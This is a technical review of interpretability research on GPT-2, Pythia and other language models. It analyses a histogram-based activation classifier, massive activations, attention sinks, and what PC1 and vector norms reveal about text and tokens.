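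Those tokens differ a lot. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, most Japanese characters take three bytes. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, found only 195 three-byte characters in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the other Japanese characters into pieces of one or two bytes. Their comparison of languages does not include Japanese, but GPT-2 needs about 3.2 times as many tokens for a Chinese sentence as for its English counterpart.

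Estimates of the size of the effect vary with the unit. Chiu (2026) compared 24 tokenizers on 15 languages and reports that GPT-2 produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. The ratio is probably so high because Japanese does not put spaces between words, so a count based on spaces treats a long stretch of text as one word. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared whole texts and found token counts differing by up to 15 times between translations.

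Levinson was struck that all capitals "behaved almost like a language", while lower case looked more like ordinary English. Tokenization may explain this. Putting a sentence in capitals changes nearly every token, because a vocabulary built from ordinary text contains few whole words in capitals. Translating it into Spanish also changes nearly every token, and a mostly English vocabulary splits many Spanish words into pieces. Lower case changes only the first word, names and abbreviations.

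In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the case of letters and found that newer models paid more attention to capitalised words in a lower-case text. But this effect depends on the contrast within a text, so it may not apply to Levinson's sentences, which were entirely in capitals.

Tokenization affects the histograms more or less directly depending on which tokens Levinson used. English, Spanish and all-capitals sentences mostly end with the same token, a full stop. If the vectors come from the last token only, differences between these kinds of text could reach them only through attention to earlier tokens, which would make the result more interesting. Japanese has its own full stop, so the last token alone would be enough to identify Japanese sentences.

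This problem affects subjects less, because each subject appears with all twelve attributes. But subjects have their own surface cues, such as the word "touchdown", and sentence length could also differ between classes. A classifier trained on token counts and sentence length, using the same train and test split, would show how much of the result these cues can explain.

### Why fewer values can give better predictions

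The full set of values includes the tail values, so a classifier that does better on the tail values alone must have been using the central values badly.

The classifier's assumption of independence is a likely reason. Values in the same vector all depend on its overall length, and the vectors at neighbouring layers are largely the same because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The classifier therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly.

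For example, suppose the curves for two pairs are Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 1.05, and a sentence's values have a standard deviation of 1.05. The second pair then gains about 0.0025 in log-likelihood per value over the first. Over 768 values and 12 layers this adds up to 22.7, which corresponds to odds of 7 billion to one. All of it comes from a single fact, that the sentence's vectors are 5% longer than usual. If that length has nothing to do with the subject, the gain is noise, and it can easily outweigh a few dozen tail values that do depend on the subject.

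Errors like this could also produce sinks, because a pair with slightly wide curves would attract every sentence whose vectors are longer than usual. Removing the central values would then weaken the sinks and raise the scores, as Levinson observed. This is a conjecture, since Levinson does not report the widths of the sink pairs' curves.

The two versions also differ in how they combine values. Whether the classifier adds or averages within a layer makes no difference in the full version, where every layer has the same number of values, but it does in the tails-only version, where the number varies. Averaging gives a layer with five tail values as much weight as one with fifty, so some of the gain could come from the changed balance between layers rather than the choice of values. Running the tails-only version with sums would show how much.

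Averaging over the tails can also favour the wrong pair. Suppose pair A has 2% of its values in the tails and pair B has 4%, with identical shapes otherwise. Every tail value is then twice as likely under B, so the tails-only score favours B for every sentence, even those from A. The full version avoids this mistake because it includes the central values. For a typical sentence from A with 768 values, the 15 or so tail values favour B by 10.6 in total, but the 753 central values favour A by 15.5. The tails-only version should therefore have strong sinks of its own if the pairs differ much in how many tail values they have. Levinson found weaker ones, so either the pairs have similar numbers of tail values or Levinson estimated new curves from the tail values alone.

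Levinson did not run the classifier on central values alone. A fair comparison would use the same number of values per layer and the same averaging. If a few dozen central values did as well as a few dozen tail values, the improvement would not be due to the values being extreme. Levinson also did not train an ordinary linear probe on the same vectors, so it is unknown how much the histograms lose by discarding each value's coordinate.

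### Do extreme magnitudes carry meaning of their own?

Levinson interprets the results as a hint of "magnitude coding", in which extreme values carry meaning regardless of their position in the vector. A weaker version is that these values give some indication of the geometry in which the model stores information.

The classifier was given activation values without their coordinates, yet it identified subjects better than any rule that ignores the sentence. The histograms of these models' activations therefore contain information about the text, which the architecture alone gave no reason to expect. A few dozen of the many hundreds of values were enough, and the improvement appeared in two model families trained by different organisations on different data.

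A classifier that works without coordinates does not show that the model doesn't use them, because an extreme value's size largely reveals its coordinate. In the earlier example of shifted coordinates, a value of 6 is about 860,000 times more likely to come from one of the five coordinates centred on 6 than from one of the 760 centred on zero, whereas a value of 0.5 could come from any of the 760. So if one of the five moves when the text is Japanese, the classifier can use the change without being told which coordinate moved.

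This would explain why the tails predict text properties well without any magnitude coding. A linear probe can use a shift of the same size in a central coordinate just as well, but in a histogram that shift is hard to distinguish among hundreds of other values.

The way transformers compute also makes a pure magnitude code unlikely. An attention or MLP block multiplies each coordinate by its own weights, so two equal values at different coordinates have different effects. To respond to a large value at any coordinate, the model would have to learn the same response separately for each one. The normalization step is an exception, because a few very large values anywhere in the vector can dominate the standard deviation. But the standard deviation affects only the scale of the result, so it can carry little detailed information about the text's subject.

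*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined five attention heads that record a token's position in the text. The length of the vectors these heads write was only weakly related to position, with correlations of at most 0.31 in absolute value. The heads instead encoded position in the vectors' coordinates, as a point on a smooth curve along fixed directions. Deleting those directions from the heads' outputs raised the model's prediction error 38 times as much as deleting control directions did. This is only weak evidence against Levinson's hypothesis, because the study does not address subjects or languages, and the length of a head's output is not the same as a few extreme values.

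A direct test would split the coordinates at random into two halves, build the density curves from one half, and classify sentences by the tail values in the other. Accuracy should change little if an extreme value means the same thing in any coordinate, but drop to near guessing if the signal comes from a few shifted coordinates. The test should first rescale the vectors to equal length, because otherwise a change in overall length would show up in both halves and look like a magnitude code.

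Levinson suggests that extreme values could be used to detect anomalous inputs with little compute. A detector needs only a reliable statistical association, so for this purpose it may not matter whether the model uses magnitudes or coordinates. But the detector would have to work on more than one set of generated sentences, and on more than four out of six models.

### The two models that failed

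Levinson found no clear reason why the tails-only version failed in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Their small size does not seem to explain it, because the method worked in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which have the same depth and width as Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, respectively.

The histograms of the two failing models do contain some information about the text. Levinson reports very high scores for Japanese in all six models, and for these two, the scores can only come from the version that uses all values.

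A difference between the Pythia and GPT-2 families would not explain the results either, since the method worked in Pythia-1B but failed in two other Pythia models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that PC1 still accounts for 88% of the variance in Pythia-160M after the first token is removed, whereas its share almost vanishes in GPT-2. The figure is 92% in Pythia-1.4B, the closest model in size to Pythia-1B that the study measured. This separates Pythia from GPT-2 but does not explain the different results within Pythia.

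The rule for layers with few tail values is a better candidate. If a layer has too few, every pair gets the same score of $\log \varepsilon$, so the layer doesn't affect the choice. If this happens at nearly every layer, the classifier has little basis for choosing.

The number of tail values depends on a model's width and the share of its values that lie in the tails. The table shows how often a layer would have three or fewer tail values if each value independently had the same probability of being in the tails.

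| Coordinates | Models | Three or fewer, if 0.2% are in the tails | Three or fewer, if 1% are in the tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M | 93% | 5% |
| 1,024 | GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M | 85% | 1% |
| 1,280 | GPT-2 Large | 74% | 0.1% |
| 2,048 | Pythia-1B | 41% | less than 0.1% |

If 0.2% of the values in every Pythia model were in the tails, Pythia-160M would average less than one usable layer per sentence, while Pythia-1B would average nine of its 16. The GPT-2 models could still have enough usable layers because their tails are heavier. In Levinson's fits, the heavy-tailed t-distribution fit best far more often for GPT-2 than for Pythia. Width and tail weight together could therefore produce the pattern Levinson found.

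The explanation is incomplete. At 0.2%, Pythia-410M would still have three or four usable layers out of 24, which should be enough to recognise at least some Japanese sentences. Levinson also mentions "tens of extreme values" per layer where the method worked. If Pythia-1B had 20 tail values per layer, about 1% of its values, Pythia-410M would have ten at the same share, and the rule would almost never apply. So the two smaller models must also have had a smaller share of their values in the tails.

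Some indirect evidence suggests that they did. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) reports the ratio of the largest activation value to the median in nine Pythia models. The ratio rises steeply with model size up to 1 billion parameters. It is 83 in the smallest model (14 million parameters) and 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B. But this ratio depends on a single value per text, which may be at a token that Levinson did not use, and it does not show how many values lie in the side peaks.

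Levinson's cautious settings for the peak finder may also have contributed. If the peak finder missed most of the side peaks in the smaller Pythia models, few values would have counted as tail values, even if the tails contained many values. The two large humps in the last layer of Pythia-160M may have caused a different problem for the peak finder, but that is only one layer in one of the two models.

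All this assumes that the tails cover the same range of values for every pair. If Levinson defined the tails separately for each pair, the same sentence could have enough tail values for one pair and too few for another. Only some pairs would then get $\log \varepsilon$, the lowest possible score, and the classifier would favour the pairs with the widest tails.

The classifier's errors would help distinguish these possibilities. When all scores are equal, a standard routine for finding the maximum returns the first item in the list, so the classifier would assign nearly every sentence to the same pair. The average F1 would then be about 0.02 for subjects, well below the 0.10 from guessing. If the tails differed between pairs, the false predictions would cluster on several pairs with wide tails. If neither pattern appeared and most layers had plenty of tail values, the rule would not be the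 cause, and the tails of these two models would carry little information about the text. Levinson has published the code, so counting the tail values per layer would settle much of this.

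## Massive activations and how little they depend on the text

The largest values in a transformer's residual stream hardly change from one text to another. Most of them occur at the first token, and they are so large that they almost entirely determine a vector's maximum, norm and kurtosis. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in which other tokens have such values, so a summary statistic that works for one model family can be misleading for the other.

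### A few values among tens of thousands

Researchers had found activation values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2 by 2021. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and studied it in many models. They call an activation value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, a short text has about 40,000 activation values per layer, and at most four of them are massive.

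Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was 1.1% of the average. Ordinary activations usually had standard deviations larger than their averages.

Sun and colleagues then changed the massive values and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In LLaMA2-13B, setting the values to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average across texts left it at 4.88. The model's predictions therefore depend on these values being present, but very little on how they vary between texts.

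An outlier dimension is a coordinate with unusually large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs at very few. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained the massive activations. They did not make this comparison for GPT-2, which has massive activations only at the first token but also has coordinates with outlying values at every position.

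### How early layers write them

Massive activations usually appear within a single early layer. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) traced them to the MLP. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why the first token triggers them regardless of the word. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention block reduces to a fixed linear transformation. This transformation moves the token's vector towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies enormously.

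The massive values at the first token can therefore reflect that token, but not the rest of the text.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a massive activation persists until later layers cancel it. Raman and colleagues measured this at coordinate 1,591 of a GPT-2 model, apparently the largest one, since the smaller ones have fewer coordinates. An early layer adds −449.8 there, and the last two layers add +169.9 and +277.1, leaving −2.9.

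This GPT-2 model performs almost as well without its massive activations. When Raman and colleagues set them to zero where the MLP produces them, perplexity rose from 14.80 to at most 14.91. The same change at the MLP's output in LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity from 4.36 to over a million. The claim that massive activations are indispensable holds for some models but not all.

### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are usually attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of later tokens' attention regardless of their own content. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes the sink as holding this surplus attention while contributing almost nothing to the output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) adds that a sink keeps the model from mixing information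 between tokens too much.

Normalization helps make a token with a massive activation usable as a fixed default for later tokens. Suppose one of the token's 768 values is 3,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of the whole vector is then about 108. Dividing by it turns the massive value into 27.7 and shrinks a typical ordinary value to about 0.02. Attention therefore receives nearly the same vector for every text.

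Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every attention head, which could absorb surplus attention. The model performed as well as a standard one and developed no massive activations. Three simpler changes to attention did not prevent them.

The sink does not require a special start marker. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the marker to the 16th position in three models, including Pythia-1B, and a sink still formed at the first position. Both the marker and the position contributed to the effect.

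### Position in GPT-2 and Pythia

A few enormous vectors can dominate the variance of a dataset. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests on GPT-2 Small with texts averaging 77 tokens, so one vector in 77 came from a first token. If the first-token vectors have length 3,000 and the others vary by about 55 around their mean, the first tokens contribute a variance of roughly 115,000 along one direction, compared with about 3,000 for everything else. PC1 would then account for about 97% of the total variance.

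The measured share is almost the same. Without the first token it nearly vanishes in GPT-2, but in Pythia it changes little.

| Model, middle layer | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with start marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |

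The same study replaced each token's value along PC1 with an average and measured the change in prediction error (cross-entropy). In GPT-2, using the average over all tokens raised the error from 3.929 to 4.728, because that average fits neither the first token nor the others. Using the average for the same token position raised it only to 3.933, so GPT-2 predicts almost as well when PC1 contains only information about position. In Pythia-160M, the average for the position raised the error more, from 3.975 to 4.054, as one would expect if some massive activations occur at different positions in different texts.

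PC1's share also depends on the layer. The table compares Pythia-160M with three untrained copies that have random weights. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Point in Pythia-160M | PC1's share, trained | PC1's share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layers 3 to 6 | 92.4–93.3% | 3.7–4.9% |
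| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

PC1's share never exceeds about 5% in the untrained models, so the dominant direction comes from training, not from the architecture alone. The MLP in layer 3 probably produces much of it. Removing the PC1 component from that MLP's output raised the prediction error from 3.975 to 4.746, while removing a random direction raised it only to 3.976. The final normalization gives all vectors a similar length, which explains why PC1's share drops to 6% there.

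A statistic taken at layer 4 can therefore reflect mostly massive activations, while the same statistic after the final normalization reflects mostly other things.

### Which tokens carry the effect in Pythia

Unusually long vectors make up 1.40% of tokens in GPT-2 and 2.87% in Pythia-1.4B. First tokens make up about 1.3%, which suggests roughly one long vector per text in GPT-2 and two in Pythia-1.4B. The study does not identify which tokens besides the first have long vectors in Pythia.

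The variance shares give a similar estimate. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance and $R = w/(1-w)$ the ratio of the variance along PC1 to all other variance. If a text has $k$ equally large massive tokens, $R$ is roughly proportional to $k$. In Pythia-160M, dropping the first token lowers $R$ from 12.2 to 7.4, so $k$ is about 2.6. In Pythia-1.4B, $R$ falls from 22.0 to 10.9, so $k$ is about 2.0.

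Longer texts also don't seem to contain more of these tokens. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 87.6% for contexts of 128 tokens, 66.6% for 512 and 33.0% for 2,049. The ratio $R$ therefore fell by a factor of 3.5 when the context length first quadrupled, and by 4.0 when it quadrupled again. $R$ would fall by a factor of 4 each time if every context had the same number of massive tokens, but would stay about the same if every full stop had a massive activation.

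After the first token, massive activations are most likely to appear at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues found them there in LLaMA2-7B. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) reports that the first full stop in a text acts like a start marker for later tokens, even when it does not end a sentence. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, this kind of punctuation attends mostly to itself in many attention heads, so its situation is nearly the same as a first token's.

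Llama-3.1-8B fits this account. When the input has a start marker, the massive activations are mainly at that marker. When it has none, PC1's share is 91% after the first token is removed, so at least one later token must also have massive activations. But the evidence for Pythia is indirect, and the position of the main sink can differ between Pythia models trained from different random seeds.

In a one-sentence text, the first full stop is usually the last token. If Levinson's experiment used the last token's vector, the Pythia histograms may describe a token with massive activations, whose values hardly depend on the sentence. That might have contributed to the failure in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, although it would not explain why the method worked in Pythia-1B. Comparing the lengths of Levinson's vectors with those of other tokens' vectors would be a quick way to check whether they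 contain massive activations.

### How they form during training

EleutherAI published about 150 intermediate versions of each Pythia model, so researchers can follow massive activations through training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) examined models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for the token with the largest activations and ranked its coordinates. They did not use the thresholds of 100 and 1,000, because small models show the same pattern at lower values.

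Which coordinates become massive depends on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed have no coordinate in common among their top three:

| Version of Pythia-410M | Three largest coordinates at the sink token |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

Within one training run, the same coordinates consistently have the largest activations. In the default version, the three that rank highest at the end of training hold the top three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000. The top three also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

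The top three coordinates accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared norm at step 16,000 and 99% at the final step, when the other 1,021 coordinates together contributed the remaining 1%.

McClendon and colleagues also trained smaller models to find out what limits the growth of massive activations. The main factor was weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak.

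These experiments also show that the ratio of the largest value to the median, which Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues used to compare Pythia models, can rise even when a massive activation is not growing. In one layer of a model with 51 million parameters, the ratio kept rising to about 400 after the largest value had peaked and begun to fall, because the median was falling faster.

### Building models without them

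If massive activations were only a side effect of the architecture, a suitable change to it should remove them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested one such change by splitting the residual stream in two and letting only a protected stream feed the final prediction. A standard transformer uses the same stream for intermediate work and for the prediction, and massive activations might be a way of handling both uses.

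A dominant coordinate still formed in the protected stream in models of 160 and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, its average magnitude was 7.0 times that of the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. Its magnitude at the first token was 3.36 times its average. A penalty meant to make the model write to the protected stream less often raised this first-token ratio to 4.69.

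Vemula concludes from fairly weak evidence that models need massive activations for some function. If a value occurred only at the first of 100 tokens, it would be 100 times as large there as on average. In the standard model this ratio was just 1.01, so the model's largest coordinate looks more like an outlier dimension than a massive activation. Normalizing the queries and keys in attention lowered the ratio to 0.13 without making predictions noticeably worse.

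This, together with the GPT-2 model that Sun and colleagues trained with extra keys and values, suggests that models benefit from a place to put surplus attention, but do not need massive activations if the architecture provides one.

### What one value of 3,000 does to a summary

In a hypothetical example, two texts have ordinary activation values with mean zero and a roughly Gaussian distribution. The standard deviation is 2 in text A and 4 in text B, a large difference. A standard deviation near 2 is realistic for the middle of GPT-2 Small. The table shows the statistics of a vector of 767 such values, before and after adding one value of 3,000.

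| Statistic | A, ordinary values | B, ordinary values | A, with 3,000 added | B, with 3,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | about 6 | about 13 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Norm | 55.4 | 110.8 | 3,000.5 | 3,002.0 |
| Variance | 4 | 16 | 11,707 | 11,719 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 3 | 765.5 | 763.9 |

From A to B, the norm doubles and the variance quadruples if the massive value is excluded, but they change by only 0.05% and 0.1% if it is included. With it included, the kurtosis is close to 766 for both A and B, the highest possible for 768 numbers. If the massive value itself varied by 1% between texts, the norm would change by 30, about 20 times the difference between A and B.

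These statistics can still separate first tokens from other tokens perfectly. If a classifier receives vectors from mixed positions, the norm or kurtosis may therefore seem to carry a strong signal when it only reflects position. A linear probe on the full vector can avoid this by giving the massive coordinate a weight of zero, but no permutation-invariant statistic can single out that coordinate.

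When activations are averaged over tokens, a massive value at the first token adds twice as much to one coordinate of the average in a text of 15 tokens as in a text of 30. That coordinate then mostly measures text length, which could be enough to tell Japanese from English in GPT-2 because their token counts differ.

Leaving out the first token solves most of this for GPT-2 but not for Pythia. Another option is to leave out every token whose vector is far longer than the median. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tried this on Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger model from Alibaba. At an early layer, removing vectors more than ten times the median length excluded 0.8% of tokens and lowered PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cut-offs of five and 20 times the median gave the same result. The cut-off did matter at a late layer, where 20 times the median removed nothing and left PC1's share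 at 75%.

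## What the norm and the dominant direction can predict

If massive activations hardly depend on the text, a probe given only the direction they dominate should fail at ordinary text classification, and removing that direction from the activations should not make a probe less accurate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports both tests. It also tests how well PC1 and the norm predict properties of individual tokens, and they do slightly better there.

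### Classifying texts with and without PC1

The study used four public datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews and Amazon Polarity contains product reviews, all labeled positive or negative. AG News sorts news items into four topics, and Emotion sorts short messages into six emotions. For each text, the researchers averaged the residual stream vectors of up to 64 tokens at a middle layer. They trained linear probes on the full average vector, on that vector with its PC1 component subtracted, and on the PC1 component alone. The table gives the average accuracy over the four tasks.

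| Model | Full vector | PC1 removed | PC1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 80.02% | 80.04% | 38.19% |
| Pythia-160M | 79.19% | 79.24% | 38.57% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.89% | 83.87% | 38.71% |

PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance between GPT-2's token vectors at this layer, yet the probe does just as well without it. The study ran the same test on eight models with up to 9 billion parameters, and removing PC1 never changed the accuracy by more than 0.17 percentage points.

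An accuracy of 38% from PC1 alone is hardly better than guessing. Two of the tasks have two classes, one has four and one has six, so uniform guessing gets

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{6}\right) = 35.4\%$$

Always choosing the largest class is more accurate than guessing at random on two of the test sets, because their classes are unbalanced. SST-2 has 444 positive and 428 negative test sentences. Emotion has 695 test messages labeled joy and 581 labeled sadness, but only 66 labeled surprise. The study used at most 500 test texts per class, which reduces the Emotion test set to 1,724 messages, 500 of them labeled joy.

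| Task | Uniform guessing | Largest class |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 50.9% |
| Amazon Polarity | 50% | 50% |
| AG News | 25% | 25% |
| Emotion | 16.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 35.4% | 38.7% |

In all three small models, PC1 alone scores at or just below the largest-class baseline. The average has a standard error of about 0.7 points with test sets of this size, so even the best PC1 score among the eight models, 39.75% for Gemma-2-9B, is not clearly above that baseline.

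PC1 could still contain a little information. The study also limited the training data to 2,000 texts per class, so joy, sadness and anger are equally common in training, although anger is much rarer in the test set. A probe that learned nothing might favour any of the three, and would average between about 35% and 39% depending on which one it favoured. A real signal may therefore account for up to three or four points of the PC1 probes' score. One possible signal is text length, which affects how much the first token's massive values add to the average.

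Being a single number does not fully explain why PC1 fails. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation vector from a few active features, each with its own direction. A probe that used only the most informative feature for each task scored 55% to 60% in the three small models. That feature had an advantage because it was selected from thousands using the labels, but even 20 features picked at random averaged 47% to 49%.

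PC1 also adds almost nothing to the accuracy of a probe that already has other features. The researchers trained a second set of autoencoders on activations with PC1 removed and gave a probe the 20 best features from these autoencoders. Adding PC1 as a 21st input changed the probe's accuracy from 74.82% to 74.77% in GPT-2 and from 79.70% to 79.83% in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-160M, accuracy stayed at 74.16%.

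### Predicting properties of single tokens

The same study used linear regression to predict five quantities for each token from its vector at the middle layer:

- the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is high when the model is uncertain
- the surprisal of the actual next token, which is high when the model gave it a low probability
- the logarithm of the current token's frequency in a large sample of text
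- the logarithm of the token's position
- the attention that the token pays to the first token in the next layer

The researchers fitted the regressions on one set of Wikipedia articles and scored them on another using $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the target's mean. For comparison, they repeated the regressions with 32 random directions in place of PC1, and with 32 random directions at right angles to PC1. The table gives the 95th percentile of the scores in each set, which only about one in twenty random directions exceeds.

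| Model and target | Full vector | PC1 | Random direction | Random, orthogonal to PC1 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small: entropy | 0.649 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| GPT-2 Small: surprisal | 0.258 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Small: frequency | 0.938 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.000 |
| GPT-2 Small: position | 0.988 | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.078 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 Small: sink attention | 0.896 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.058 |
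| Pythia-1.4B: entropy | 0.736 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Pythia-1.4B: surprisal | 0.324 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B: frequency | 0.926 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B: position | 0.926 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
| Pythia-1.4B: sink attention | 0.850 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

PC1 and the norm predict position best, probably because they identify the first token. Suppose every text has 77 tokens, about the average in this data, and a variable is 1 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. Let $p = 1/77$ be the share of first tokens and $\Delta = 3.43$ the gap between the average log position of the other tokens and that of the first. Log position has a variance of 0.83, so this variable alone would reach

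$$R^2 = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{0.83} \approx 0.18$$

PC1 reaches 0.17 in GPT-2. A score of this size therefore does not require PC1 to distinguish the 20th token from the 60th.

The slightly higher score in Pythia-1.4B suggests that its other massive tokens also come early in the text. If each text had a second vector of equal norm at position 20, the same calculation would give only about 0.11.

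Recognising the first token also helps predict entropy, because the model has almost no context after a single token and its predictions are less certain. In GPT-2, removing PC1 from the full vector lowers the score for entropy from 0.649 to 0.597 and the score for position from 0.988 to 0.826. These drops are close to the scores PC1 achieves alone, so a linear regression cannot recover most of PC1's information from the rest of the vector. In Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 lowers the score by at most 0.001 on any target.

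### Why a random direction does as well as PC1

A massive vector is so long that it stands out along almost any direction. In the earlier GPT-2 example, first-token vectors had a length of 3,000, and the others varied by about 55 around their mean. A vector's component along a random direction in 768 dimensions is typically 1/28 of its length. Along such a direction, the first token's component is about 108 and the others have a spread of about 2, so the first token is still easy to recognise. The smaller scale doesn't matter, because a regression can multiply its input by any constant.

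Directions orthogonal to PC1 capture little of the massive vectors, and their scores for position drop to 0.078 in GPT-2 and 0.050 in Pythia-1.4B. They predict frequency better than PC1 does, presumably because massive values no longer obscure the differences between ordinary tokens.

Massive tokens can be a problem for any study that finds a direction with a modest correlation to some property of the text. If the data include these tokens, and the property differs between the start of a text and the rest, many arbitrary directions would show a similar correlation.

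### A rank correlation of 0.55 and an R² of 0.002

The results for token frequency seem contradictory. In Pythia-1.4B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared token frequency with how far the PC1 component was from its mean. After the first position, the rank correlation had a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.56. But a regression predicting log frequency from PC1 had an $R^2$ of only 0.002.

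PC1 components can have a clear rank correlation with log frequency and an $R^2$ near zero because a rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Suppose 97% of tokens have PC1 components with a standard deviation of 1, and these correlate with log frequency at 0.56. The other 3%, the massive tokens, have a component of 300 whatever their frequency. They take the top 3% of ranks and barely change the ranks of the rest, so the rank correlation over all tokens is still about 0.51. But $R^2$ drops from 0.31 for the ordinary tokens to about 0.0001 for all tokens. A line steep enough to fit the ordinary tokens would predict frequencies that are far too high for the massive ones, so the best-fitting line is almost flat.

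PC1 therefore carries information about ordinary tokens, but a linear regression misses it because the differences among those tokens are small compared with the massive values. Replacing values with their ranks, or leaving out the longest vectors, would probably recover some of this information.

At the first position, the rank correlation is −0.62, so common words have slightly smaller massive values than rare ones. Even tiny differences can produce a strong rank correlation.

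The rank correlation with frequency may not hold for the norm, even though the norm's correlation with PC1 in Pythia-1.4B is above 0.999. Massive tokens alone can produce a correlation that high. Suppose that, in the example above, the norm is also 300 for massive tokens and varies with a standard deviation of 1 among the others, with no relation to PC1. The overall correlation would still be 0.9996, almost exactly what the study measured after the first position.

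The norm predicts sink attention better than PC1 does in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers left out the first position for this target, which removes nearly all of GPT-2's massive activations. In GPT-2, the norm then scores 0.058, more than the random directions, while PC1 predicts nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the massive activations are mostly at the start marker, the norm scores 0.166 and PC1 only 0.009. In Pythia, where other massive tokens remain, both scores are close to zero. The length of an ordinary vector can therefore be informative, but only once massive tokens are excluded.

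### Norm as a signal of reasoning

Recent work on larger models reports much stronger signals in the norm. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of response to the same questions from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, the norm was consistently higher while the model was reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, it was higher across the layers, with the largest gap in the late ones.

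Their explanation is geometric. Let $b$ be the average vector of a direct answer and $r$ what reasoning adds to it. Then

$$\|b+r\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \|r\|^2 + 2\,b\cdot r$$

If $r$ is nearly orthogonal to $b$, the last term is close to zero and the norm has to grow. Zhang and colleagues report measurements that roughly support this assumption. However, the argument applies to any added content orthogonal to the rest, so a higher norm is not specific to reasoning. The two kinds of response also differ in wording and length, so a simple classifier could probably tell them apart from the text alone.

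They also trained sparse autoencoders to find features that are more active during reasoning. Across all layers, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with these features in four models. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because both quantities rise steeply in the last quarter of the layers, and any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate when all layers are pooled.

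The correlation with the entropy of the model's final prediction is more convincing. It was between 0.52 and 0.67 over the last quarter of the layers. A token's final entropy is the same for every layer, so growth with depth cannot produce this correlation.

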